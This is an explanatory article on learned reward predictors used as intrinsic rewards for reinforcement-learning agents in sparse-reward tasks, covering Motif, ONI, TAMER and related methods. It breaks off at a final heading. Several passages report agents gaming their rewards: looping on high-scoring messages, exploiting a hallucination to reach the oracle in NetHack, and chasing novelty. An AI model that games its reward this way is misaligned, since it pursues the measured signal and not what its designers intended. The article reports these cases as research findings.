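# Learned Reward Predictors as Intrinsic Rewards in Sparse-Reward Environments

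## What is a learned intrinsic reward, and why would a sparse task need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. A learned intrinsic reward is an extra training signal for the agent. Designers train a model, the reward predictor, on feedback about which situations or behaviours are better, then add its output to the reward the task gives. The technique suits tasks that give a reward only on success, because an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from.

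The basic vocabulary is standard, and Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out compactly. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (the picture on a game screen, say), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

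G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts at an earlier step. A reward of 1 that arrives 300 steps later is worth about 0.05 now at γ = 0.99 and about 0.74 at γ = 0.999. The environment reward, which much of the literature calls the extrinsic reward, comes from the task, such as a game's score or a 1 for reaching the goal.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, stresses that the agent generates its own training data by acting. It has no set of labelled examples, so what it can learn depends on where its actions take it. Exploration means taking actions for what they may reveal, while giving up some reward already within reach. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. This works when rewards are dense, meaning that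 a reward follows almost every action. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) contrasts this with sparse rewards, where random deviations are close to useless because a reward arrives only after a long sequence of specific actions.

### A corridor of twenty choices

For example, an agent in a corridor might have to choose left or right 20 times. One option is correct each time, and any error ends the episode and returns the agent to the start. The twentieth correct choice earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) episodes. Half of its episodes end at the first choice, and about one in a thousand reaches ten correct choices.

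The agent learns nothing from the failed episodes. Their return is zero whether the first choice was right or wrong, so a learning rule that compares returns cannot favor either choice. A person would take the trip back to the start as a clue, but the learning rule uses only reward. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that under uniformly random play, a sparse task will probably yield returns of zero for every state and action the agent tries.

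A simulator running a hundred episodes a second gets through a million in about three hours. But the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of choices, so a corridor of 40 choices would take the same simulator about 350 years.

Researchers use a close relative of this corridor, called "deep sea", as a test. It is one of the experiments that Osband, Doron and colleagues collected in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent descends an N × N grid one row at a time and earns 1 only if it moves right at every step. Each move right also carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the immediate rewards discourage the moves that lead to the large reward. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Osband and colleagues ran three agents on grids up to N = 50, and only the one built for efficient exploration coped with the larger sizes. The earlier *Deep Exploration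 via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an algorithm that deliberately heads for untried cells finds the best policy within N episodes, while random play at N = 50 needs 2⁵⁰ episodes on average, about a million billion.

The most direct remedy is to write a denser reward by hand, a practice called reward shaping. Success can depend on a single term. In a simulated task from *MIMEx* (Lin and Jabri, 2023) where a robot picks up an object, an ordinary agent exploring by random noise succeeded more than 80% of the time with the full hand-written reward, but failed completely without one of the dense terms. The designer also has to know what to reward. Aubret and colleagues observe that in navigation, a correct local reward requires the shortest path to the goal, and computing that path already solves the task. Hand-written terms also tend to contain mistakes, which can change which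 behaviour is best. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, avoids changing the best behaviour by adding only the discounted change in some function of the state.

### Paying for novelty

Another remedy, which needs no knowledge of the task, is to give the agent an intrinsic reward. The training system adds this reward to any that the task provides. Machine learning borrowed the idea from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, as when a student does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Most intrinsic rewards have been novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

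The simplest intrinsic reward is a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n for a state s that the agent has visited n times. Counts fail when states are images, because almost no image occurs twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore introduced pseudo-counts, which are computed from a model that estimates how probable each state is. If seeing a state once more barely raises its estimated probability, the method treats the state as familiar.

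Prediction error is another measure. A model learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the bonus equals the size of its error. The error shrinks as the surroundings become familiar, but not where the outcome is random. OpenAI's *reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a demonstration in a maze containing a television that played random channels, where the agent could stay in front of the screen and keep collecting the bonus. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

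Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed a bonus that avoids the randomness. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a vector f(x). The other, f̂, trains on the agent's own experience to reproduce that vector. The bonus is the squared distance ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². It is large for observations unlike those in the agent's past and small for familiar ones, and because f is a fixed function, there is no coin toss for f̂ to fail at. (The RND literature calls f̂ the "predictor". It predicts arbitrary features and has nothing to do with a reward predictor.)

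Their test case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play. RND averaged 8,152 points there, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. On *Pitfall!*, where positive rewards are rarer still, the algorithm found none with or without the bonus. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) later found that the bonus fades as f̂ adapts and barely changes when the state changes slightly.

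Even a perfect novelty signal would be limited, because a new state is not necessarily a useful one. Once the RND agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, Burda and colleagues saw it repeatedly jump back and forth over a moving skull and walk between laser gates. They tentatively attribute this to such dangerous states being hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent also failed to learn to save its keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the last room lies behind two of those doors, so a player must leave easier doors shut. The novelty of the last room was too distant to outweigh the immediate reward for opening a door.

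These methods have performed worse in independent comparison than in their originally reported results. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same underlying agent and the same 200 million frames of play. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on easy games they generally hurt performance. The version of RND tested left out some techniques found to be important in the original work, so the result is stronger evidence against the bonus alone than against the complete method.

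### Paying for progress

A reward predictor scores behaviour by a learned judgement of what counts as progress. The idea comes from learning from human feedback, where people compare pieces of behaviour and a model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores (usually through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other). *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead of people to compare pairs of messages from the dungeon game *NetHack*, trained a predictor on its preferences, and used the predictor's output as an intrinsic reward. The paper illustrates the benefit with a key and a locked door. Common sense links the two immediately, but an agent without it cannot know that keys matter until it has opened a door with one.

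A reward from a learned predictor is intrinsic only in the loose sense that the training system supplies it, rather than the task. Aubret and colleagues follow a stricter definition, in which an intrinsic reward must not depend on what the observations mean, and they class intrinsic motivation as learning without expert feedback. A reward predictor is meant to capture what the observations mean, and it learns this from feedback.

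We can use the corridor to compare what the agent would receive from each kind of reward. Suppose the agent has played 1,024 random episodes, and a predictor has learned from feedback to score each position by the fraction of correct choices already made. Suppose also that the corridor has a side door leading to an empty room.

| Where the agent arrives | Expected earlier visits | Environment reward | Count bonus (1/√n) | Predicted reward |
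|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 correct choice | 512 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| After 5 correct choices | 32 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| After 10 correct choices | 1 | 0 | about 1 | 0.50 |
| Goal, first arrival | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Empty side room, first arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The count bonus works well in the bare corridor. Errors send the agent back, so it always visits deeper positions less often and gets a larger bonus for reaching them. The side room also earns a novelty bonus, even though entering it makes no progress. One such room distracts the agent only briefly, because the bonus decays with repeated visits, but ten thousand of them could occupy the agent for most of its training. The predictor doesn't reward the agent for entering any of these rooms if its scores are right, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are. If the predictor wrongly scores the side room as progress, the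 agent receives a reward on every visit, and that reward doesn't decay.

### The composite reward

Designers normally add the two signals at every step:

r_total = r_env + β·r_pred

Here r_env is the environment reward, r_pred the predicted reward, and β the mixing weight. Novelty bonuses use the same formula, with the bonus in place of r_pred. In the corridor, with β = 0.05 and discounting ignored, an episode that fails after ten correct choices earns about 0.14 instead of nothing, and a complete run earns about 1.53. The size of β matters because at β = 1 the predicted rewards along a complete run would add up to 10.5, far more than the task's own reward of 1.

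Researchers can also drop r_env and train the agent on the predictor alone, as Klissarov and colleagues did in some experiments. This is often the only option when learning a reward from human feedback, because the task has no reward of its own. Any mistakes in the predictor then shape what the agent learns to pursue, with no task reward to correct them. With the composite reward, the task reward can offset a mistaken score once the agent has found the real goal.

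However, this protection starts only when the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, r_env is zero at every step, so the total reward is β·r_pred. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so the composite reward defines the same problem as the predictor alone. If an error in the predictor keeps the agent from ever reaching the goal, the environment reward never corrects it.

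The environment reward can also differ from the true objective, which is what the designers want. *NetHack*'s score is a fair measure of skill, but agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon to earn points for reaching new levels, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Burda and colleagues noted a similar problem: if an agent's return kept accumulating past "game over", the agent could do well by repeatedly taking an easy reward near the start and dying on purpose. The environment reward can therefore correct a predictor only to the extent that it tracks the true objective.

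### Exploration and credit assignment

An added reward can help in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can help with exploration by leading the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached. It can also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later outcome.

The corridor begins as an exploration problem because the agent hardly ever sees the goal. In a small example from Pignatelli and colleagues, by contrast, the agent easily finds the reward by acting at random. It makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it ends at the rewarding square. The agent has to learn that the later choices don't matter, and it could learn this from a predicted reward given right after the first choice.

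Most hard tasks contain both problems. Suppose the corridor agent succeeds once, and the update raises its probability of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 0.6 at all 20 points. Its next success would still take about 27,000 episodes on average. A predictor that rewards each correct choice shortens the wait before the first success. It also shortens the time from there to reliable success, because the agent gets feedback on each choice without waiting for the reward at the end of the corridor to propagate back.

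Exploration is not the only difficulty in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard example of a hard-exploration game. According to Burda and colleagues, even a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so the early failures of learning algorithms there were not necessarily failures to explore. Ali Taïga and colleagues likewise suspect that progress on several games considered hard to explore is due more to better credit assignment than to exploration bonuses. A higher final score doesn't show whether an added reward helped the agent find rewards or learn from them. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how many distinct states the agent reached before its first environment reward and how many episodes it then needed to repeat the success reliably.

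## How is the predictor trained and combined with the environment's reward?

Designers build and use a learned intrinsic reward in six steps: they collect observations, obtain feedback on them, fit a predictor to the feedback, post-process its output, add the result to the task reward, and run reinforcement learning on the sum. Motif, the *NetHack* system built by Klissarov and colleagues, follows these steps strictly in order, so it is the main example here. Other systems run several steps at once, or use the predictor for something other than an added reward.

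### Collecting observations and obtaining feedback

*NetHack* shows the player a map of a dungeon. About 10% to 20% of screens also include a short text message, such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages as captions, so a language model can evaluate events without interpreting the map or being given the controls.

To gather varied messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard agent on the game's score for a billion steps, saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The resulting dataset of about 10 million observations mixes clumsy early play with more competent play and contains no actions or rewards.

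They then drew 500,000 pairs of observations and gave the two messages in each pair to Llama 2 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They prompted the model to summarize the game and its goal, analyze both messages, and answer 1, 2 or "None". The prompt also included a preference for agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. A program searched each reply for the answer, prompted the model once more if it found no answer, and discarded the pair after a second failure. When the two messages were identical, the program recorded "no preference" without running the model.

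In one published example, Llama chose a message reporting a staircase leading up and an orcish helmet on the floor over one that read "It's solid stone." The reasons in its reply were that a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon and that the helmet might help in combat. The first reason is wrong because this staircase leads up. The label may still be sensible, but the predictor trains only on labels, so later steps would not reveal a bad reason behind one.

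### Fitting scores to the comparisons

The predictor is a neural network that assigns each observation x a raw score u(x). Motif's network takes only the message as input, one character at a time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of two observations, a and b, into the probability that the labeller prefers a:

P(a ≻ b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to the label that the labeller actually chose. For a single pair, the loss is:

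- −log P(a ≻ b) if the label is a
- −log P(b ≻ a) if the label is b
- −½ log P(a ≻ b) − ½ log P(b ≻ a) if the label is "no preference"

The last line treats "no preference" as half a vote for each side.

For example, suppose that "You descend the stairs." has a score of 1.0 and "It's solid stone." a score of 0.2. The gap is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that the labeller prefers the stairs. The loss and the resulting change then depend on the label:

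| Label | Loss | Change in the stairs score | Change in the stone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Stone | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| No preference | 0.77 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

The changes come from one gradient step of size 1 applied directly to the scores. After the "stairs" label, the scores become 1.31 and −0.11, and the probability rises to 0.81. A "no preference" label moves the scores closer together, and its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when they are equal. Real training changes the network's weights instead of individual scores, so an update on this pair also changes the scores of similar messages. This lets the predictor score messages that the labeller never compared.

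The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, but adding 5 to the agent's reward at every step would reward it for making episodes last longer. The comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point, so designers have to choose one.

The size of a gap measures how consistently the labeller prefers one observation, not how much more useful that observation is. If the labeller prefers a to b in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log 9, or about 2.2. At 99% it is about 4.6. A labeller who always prefers two gold pieces to one therefore produces a large gap for a small difference in wealth. With perfectly consistent labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best and the gap's final size depends on when training stops. Klissarov and colleagues stopped after ten passes through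 the data, at around the point where the loss on a held-out fifth of the pairs levelled off.

### Post-processing the scores

Motif changes the raw scores in three ways before the agent receives them. It subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a normalised score z. It replaces any score below the median with 0. Finally, it divides what remains by a power of the number of times the message has appeared:

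r_pred = z(m) / N(m)³ if z(m) is at or above the median, otherwise 0

Here m is the message and N(m) is its count in the current episode.

The cut at the median reduces the noise from an imperfect labeller, but it also removes penalties. Messages about kicking the pet kitten and collapsing under a heavy load were among those with the lowest scores. After the cut, these events receive zero reward, the same as a dull message. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold discards some meaning to reduce noise.

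Dividing by N³ limits what an agent can earn by repeating itself. The paper's definition of N leaves open whether the first sighting counts as 0 or 1, but 0 would mean dividing by zero. If the first sighting counts as 1, a message with z = 1.5 pays 1.5 the first time, 0.19 the second, 0.06 the third and 0.02 the fourth. Even if the message appeared forever, the total would be:

1.5 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …) ≈ 1.5 × 1.202 ≈ 1.8

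So repeating one message forever pays at most about 1.2 times its score. The exponent matters here, because a smaller one may set no limit at all:

| Exponent on N | Total after 10 appearances | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no count) | 10 × score | 1,000 × score | none |
| 1 | 2.9 × score | 7.5 × score | none |
| 2 | 1.55 × score | 1.64 × score | 1.645 × score |
| 3 (Motif) | 1.20 × score | 1.20 × score | 1.202 × score |

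When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, their agent fell into endless loops. Llama's preferences favoured messages about armour and weapons, which is reasonable because collecting these items makes a player stronger. But in this version of the task the agent had no actions for using them. It kept returning to them anyway, and without the count it received the full reward each time. Performance was otherwise robust to a wide range of exponents and thresholds.

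The limit applies to each distinct message and resets at the start of every episode. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" have separate counts, so an agent can get more reward by killing a variety of monsters than by killing only newts, which is probably desirable. However, messages that differ only in the number of gold pieces also have separate counts, so an agent could in principle be rewarded many times for nearly the same message.

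### Adding the reward and training the agent

Motif puts a weight on each of the two rewards:

r_total = w_env·r_env + w_pred·r_pred

The weight on the predicted reward was 0.1 throughout the main experiments. The weight on the environment reward, w_env, was 0.1 when the task was to maximise the game's score and 10 on the sparse tasks. Dividing the predicted reward's weight by w_env gives the equivalent mixing weight β, which was 1 for the score task and 0.01 for the sparse tasks.

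The sparse tasks give a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, so a success nominally adds 500 to the weighted total. Seeing a message with z = 1.5 for the first time adds 0.15. A success therefore adds over 3,000 times as much, and the predicted reward matters mainly while successes are still rare or absent. On the score task, where the environment rewards the agent often, Klissarov and colleagues got the best performance with roughly equal weights. Increasing the weight on the environment's reward eventually reduced performance to that of an agent trained on the score alone.

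Motif needs no special reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can change the policy. At every step, the training system computes the new message's score, divides it by the count, and passes the weighted sum to PPO as the reward. The predictor is frozen during this phase and gets no new feedback. The language model is not used either. The predictor is a small network that can score messages fast enough for an agent playing about 20,000 frames per second, which a 70-billion-parameter model could not do. After training, the policy chooses actions from observations alone, without the predictor.

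### Labelling the agent's own experience

Motif needs a varied dataset before it can train a predictor, and its dataset came from agents trained on the game's score. A task with only a sparse reward has no such score to train on. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that collecting varied data often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, and the lack of such a reward is the problem the predictor is meant to solve. By their count, Motif's dataset took an extra billion steps of play. Motif used ten seeds, which suggests ten runs of that length.

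The ONI system starts with no dataset and trains the predictor and the agent at the same time. The main obstacle is that the language model labels messages much more slowly than the agent takes steps. In a typical run, the agent took two billion steps in 19 to 20 hours, or nearly 30,000 a second, while the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled about 810,000 messages, or about 12 a second. If the agent had to wait for a label at every step, the same run would take several years.

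ONI labels asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for the language model. The agent plays 480 copies of the game in parallel while the language model runs on a separate machine. A dedicated process sends messages to that machine and collects the labels, and a background thread stores them as they arrive. Meanwhile, the main training process keeps updating the agent with the current predictor. This design kept 80% to 95% of the original training speed, but the language model labels at most about 0.04% of the observations.

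With so few labels, the order of labelling matters. ONI uses a last-in, first-out queue, so the language model always labels the newest message next, and older ones may never get a label. This concentrates the labels on what the agent is currently doing. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity and suggest that selecting messages by the predictor's uncertainty might work better. Running the language model on four GPUs instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but didn't significantly change the agent's performance, perhaps because many of the extra labels were redundant.

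Zheng and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor.

**Lookup table.** The language model labels a single message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the system stores the label in a table H. A message without a label pays nothing:

r_pred = H(m) if m is in the table, otherwise 0

**Classifier.** A neural network trains on the same labels and outputs p(x), the probability that observation x is helpful. The reward is 1 if this probability exceeds a threshold η, which was 0.5 in the main experiments:

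r_pred = 1 if p(x) > η, otherwise 0

**Ranking model.** The language model compares pairs of messages, and a network trains on the comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss as Motif. Motif can calculate the mean, standard deviation and median of its scores once, from a fixed dataset. ONI's dataset keeps growing, so it uses a running mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z(x) = (u(x) − μ) / σ

r_pred = z(x) if z(x) > ν, otherwise 0

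The cut-off ν was 0, the median of a standard normal distribution. All three versions then divide the reward by N³, as Motif does.

The lookup table has no network to train, but it can't score a message that differs by even one character from those it contains. The classifier can generalise to similar messages. Both methods give the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare artefact if the two finds count as helpful. The prompt reserves the positive label for "extremely helpful" messages and gives "That door is closed." as an example of a neutral one. The ranking model can express degrees of progress. In the *NetHack* experiments, though, the classifier was only modestly better than the lookup table, and the ranking model showed no significant advantage over the classifier. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the early game contains too few distinct messages for the differences to matter.

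When the predictor is trained online, the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, so the agent's estimates of future reward can be out of date. With the lookup table, a message earns no reward until its label arrives and may earn a reward of 1 the next time it appears. With the ranking model, a message's normalised score shifts whenever μ and σ do. The predictor could also overfit to the first few labels, so ONI updates its network only briefly as each new batch arrives until it has 25,000 labels, and continuously after that. The benefit of online training is that the predictor gets new labels as the agent reaches new parts of the game, where a frozen predictor would have to rely on older data.

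### Biasing actions instead of adding reward

A predictor can also influence which actions the agent tries, without changing the reward it learns from. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares eight ways of using a predictor alongside a task reward. The predictor comes from TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER uses regression to fit a function Ĥ(s, a) of state s and action a to these signals. Each signal is already a number, so TAMER needs no comparisons.

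An agent can take the action with the highest Ĥ. In earlier experiments, such agents learned quickly, but many agents trained on the task reward eventually outperformed them. Knox and Stone wanted to combine the fast early learning with the better final performance. Their task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top of one. The environment gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The learning algorithm, SARSA(λ), estimates an action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s.

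The table compares each method's performance over 500 episodes with that of SARSA(λ) alone. The weight w shrinks by 2% after every episode, while c is constant.

| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Total reward over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Adds w·Ĥ(s, a) to the task reward | Better |
| Extra feature | Gives Ĥ(s, a) to the agent as an input | Worse |
| Initial values | Trains Q to match c·Ĥ before learning starts | No consistent gain |
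| Q augmentation | Adds c·Ĥ(s, a) to Q when choosing actions and when updating | Better |
| Extra action | Adds an option to do what Ĥ recommends | Better with one trainer's Ĥ, much worse with the other's |
| Action biasing | Adds w·Ĥ(s, a) to Q only when choosing actions | Best |
| Control sharing | Takes Ĥ's preferred action with a probability that shrinks over time | Second best |
| Potential-based shaping | Adds reward for changes in the highest Ĥ available in a state | Little effect |

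These results use pessimistic starting values of Q, which suited most of the methods. SARSA(λ) on its own did better with optimistic values, so that version is the baseline. Knox and Stone explain that optimism interferes with guidance because it makes untried actions look better. If every value starts at 0 and a good run takes about 120 steps, each with a negative reward, the estimate for any action falls once the agent tries it. Steering the agent toward good actions therefore makes them look worse than the untried ones. This should be less of a problem in a task where the reward is 0 until success and never negative, because a starting value of 0 is pessimistic there.

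Almost all the combinations that finished ahead of SARSA(λ) after 500 episodes were still ahead when SARSA(λ) was given 1,000, so the gains went beyond faster early learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) then retested four of the methods with a range of weights and a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks, earning more total and final reward than either SARSA(λ) or the trainer's model alone. Q augmentation came next, followed by adding the predicted reward, which made no significant difference on cart pole even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that a predictor helps more when it directly affects the choice of action than when it affects the updates to Q.

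One likely reason is that Ĥ resembles a return more than a reward for a single step, because a trainer who approves of an action is usually judging where it will lead. Adding Ĥ to the reward at every step therefore counts the same expected outcome many times. In mountain car, if the weighted approval is 1.5 per step, the agent gains 0.5 on each approved step after the task's penalty of 1, so a slower route to the top earns more total reward. With action biasing, Q remains an estimate of the task's own return. If Ĥ is wrong, the agent explores badly for a while, but it has no false rewards to unlearn when Ĥ's weight shrinks.

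Motif's scores are partly like this. "The door opens." is among its highest-scoring messages because of what may lie behind the door. But action biasing would be hard to apply to Motif, because its predictor scores a message that appears after the agent has acted. Similarly, if a predictor scored positions in a corridor, the agent would need to know which positions left and right lead to before it could use the scores to bias its choice. It could learn a model of the environment to predict this, but the model would add another source of error.

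It is also unclear how far the ranking of methods carries over to sparse rewards. Knox and Stone expected human feedback to be especially useful where an agent receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal, but both of their tasks give a reward at every step. In a sparse task with Q starting at 0, action biasing would make the agent follow Ĥ alone until the first success. This works if Ĥ ranks the actions correctly in every state along the way. Adding Ĥ to the reward also lets the agent learn to pass through low-scoring states to reach a high-scoring one, because Q then includes later predicted rewards.

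The 2012 experiments also let a person train the agent during reinforcement learning, as ONI later did with a language model. For this, Knox and Stone made the weight on Ĥ depend on how recently the trainer had worked with the agent in similar situations:

w = c·(e·f) / ‖f‖₁

The vector f describes the current state and action with numbers between 0 and 1, and ‖f‖₁ is their sum. The vector e holds a memory trace for each of these numbers. A trace rises toward 1 while the trainer is active in matching situations, and decays otherwise. The weight is therefore near its maximum c where training was recent, and near 0 elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed SARSA(λ) in this setting, but three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

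### Using the predictor only in pretraining

Another option is to use the predicted reward early and remove it before the agent trains on the real task. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced LAMP, a method that does this with simulated robot arms. LAMP's predictor is R3M, a vision-language model trained on videos of people with written descriptions of their actions. Given the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction such as "pick up the mug", R3M scores how well the instruction describes the change between the images. LAMP uses R3M without further training, so the predictor gets no feedback from the robot's own tasks.

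Adeniji and colleagues plotted these scores along expert demonstrations and found that they were noisy and didn't rise steadily as the expert approached the goal. They therefore didn't use the scores as a task reward, since an agent trained to maximise them would be unlikely to learn the intended behaviour. Errors in the scores do less harm in pretraining, where the agent only has to become familiar with useful kinds of movement.

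During pretraining, every episode has a different instruction, different objects, and usually different textures on the table and background. ChatGPT wrote the instructions. The policy receives the instruction along with the camera image, and trains on a mixture of the predicted reward and a novelty bonus:

r_pretrain = α·r_novelty + (1 − α)·r_pred

The novelty bonus comes from Plan2Explore, a method that rewards the agent for reaching states where several learned models' predictions of what will happen next differ. An α of 0.9 worked well, which puts most of the nominal weight on novelty, although the actual balance also depends on the size of each reward. The predictor was meant to direct some of the exploration toward objects and actions that people would describe in words.

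For each final task, Adeniji and colleagues then chose a roughly matching instruction, kept it fixed, and trained the policy on the task's reward alone. LAMP learned faster than an agent starting from scratch and matched or beat pretraining on novelty alone. The comparison used three random seeds per method.

Once the predictor is removed, its mistakes can't affect the rewards in the final stage, but the agent also gets no further guidance if pretraining hasn't brought it close enough to the goal. The experiments don't show how serious this problem would be in a sparse task, because the final tasks used dense, hand-written rewards computed from the simulator's exact state.

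## How much does it speed learning in hard-exploration games?

If the agent would eventually have succeeded without help, a learned reward saves part of the training, and experimenters can measure how much. Otherwise, the comparison is between some success and none, so a speed-up factor has no meaning. Published game experiments cover both cases. Most use *NetHack*, and the studies of Motif and ONI share two authors, so independent checks are scarce.

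### Written instructions in *Montezuma's Revenge*

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) measured a saving of about 28% in training on short tasks in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They trained a predictor called LEARN to judge whether an agent was following a written instruction. The training data came from 2,708 three-second clips of 20 human games, which online workers described as if telling a friend what to do. After filtering, 6,870 descriptions remained.

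LEARN receives the instruction and a list f of how often the agent has used each action so far. It doesn't receive the screen. It outputs the probability that the actions and the instruction are related, and the agent's reward is the discounted change in a score φ:

φ(f) = P(related) − P(unrelated)

r_pred = γ·φ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

This is a form of potential-based shaping. When the instruction was "climb down the ladder", moving down was the only common action associated with a higher score.

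Goyal and colleagues then set 15 tasks in various rooms of the game, each requiring the agent to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal for a reward of 1. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps per run. For each task, they did ten runs with the task reward alone and ten runs for each of three instructions with LEARN's reward added. Agents with the added reward succeeded 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 without it, which is 69% more (the paper reports 60%). They reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps.

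The added reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on one, and made no significant difference on three. The instructions for the task it slowed involved jumping. Players often jump while moving left or right and describe all of these moves as "jump", so LEARN had trouble linking the word to the right actions.

These tasks are much easier than the full game. An unaided agent succeeded hundreds of times in 500,000 steps, while a random agent in the full game needs a few hundred thousand steps to find the first key once. The tasks also differed in difficulty by orders of magnitude, and the averages mostly reflect the easiest ones, so the task-by-task comparison is better evidence than the 69%.

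### Motif's results on *NetHack*

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on tasks where an unaided agent often makes no progress. They compared it with the same PPO agent trained on the environment reward alone, and with one that also received an RND novelty bonus. They averaged each result over ten random seeds. They tried six weights for the RND bonus, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain RND's results.

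| Task | Environment reward | Task reward alone | With RND | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Game points | Moderate score | Little or no gain | Higher score from predicted reward alone, highest with both rewards |
| Staircase, level 2 | 50 on arrival | Learns more slowly than Motif | Slower than Motif but ends higher | Learns fastest but ends below RND |
| Staircase, level 3 | 50 on arrival | 0% success | 0% success | Progress, and more with both rewards |
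| Staircase, level 4 | 50 on arrival | 0% success | 0% success | Progress, and more with both rewards |
| Oracle | 50 for finding a character deep in the dungeon | No meaningful progress | No meaningful progress | About 30% success with both rewards |

The two deeper staircase tasks are the clearest evidence that predicted reward can help an agent explore, but they also suit Motif unusually well. Its prompt included going down the stairs as an example of good play, and "You descend the stairs." was one of the predictor's highest-scoring messages. The Motif agent therefore got a reward for each intermediate descent, while the comparison agents got no task reward until they reached the target level.

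The oracle result needs more caution. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), much of the 30% came from an exploit that earlier algorithms had not found, in which the agent ate a hallucinogen that made an ordinary monster look like the oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues counted only successes without hallucination, Motif with both rewards still found the oracle, but less often.

On the easiest staircase task, RND's novelty bonus was enough to find the goal. Motif learned faster, but RND eventually reached a higher success rate. One possible reason is that Motif also rewards fighting monsters and opening doors, which can delay or kill an agent that only needs to walk to the stairs.

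Unlike the other tasks, the score task has a fairly dense environment reward. Even so, an agent trained only on Motif's predicted reward scored higher than one trained on the score itself. It killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. Training on both rewards made the agent use these skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner.

Training on the score can favour short-term gains. For example, the player's pet helps to fight monsters, but killing it earns points. Agents trained on the score killed the pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% (with a wide spread of 25 percentage points) for agents trained on predicted reward.

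Better credit assignment probably explains part of the gain. Klissarov and colleagues compare Motif's reward for events such as opening a door to a value function, which estimates future return from the current state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes follow-up work that found that rewards from language-model feedback correlate strongly with agents' value functions at the end of training. A reward that already resembles these values saves the agent some of the work of learning them, even when the agent finds rewards easily.

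### More distant goals

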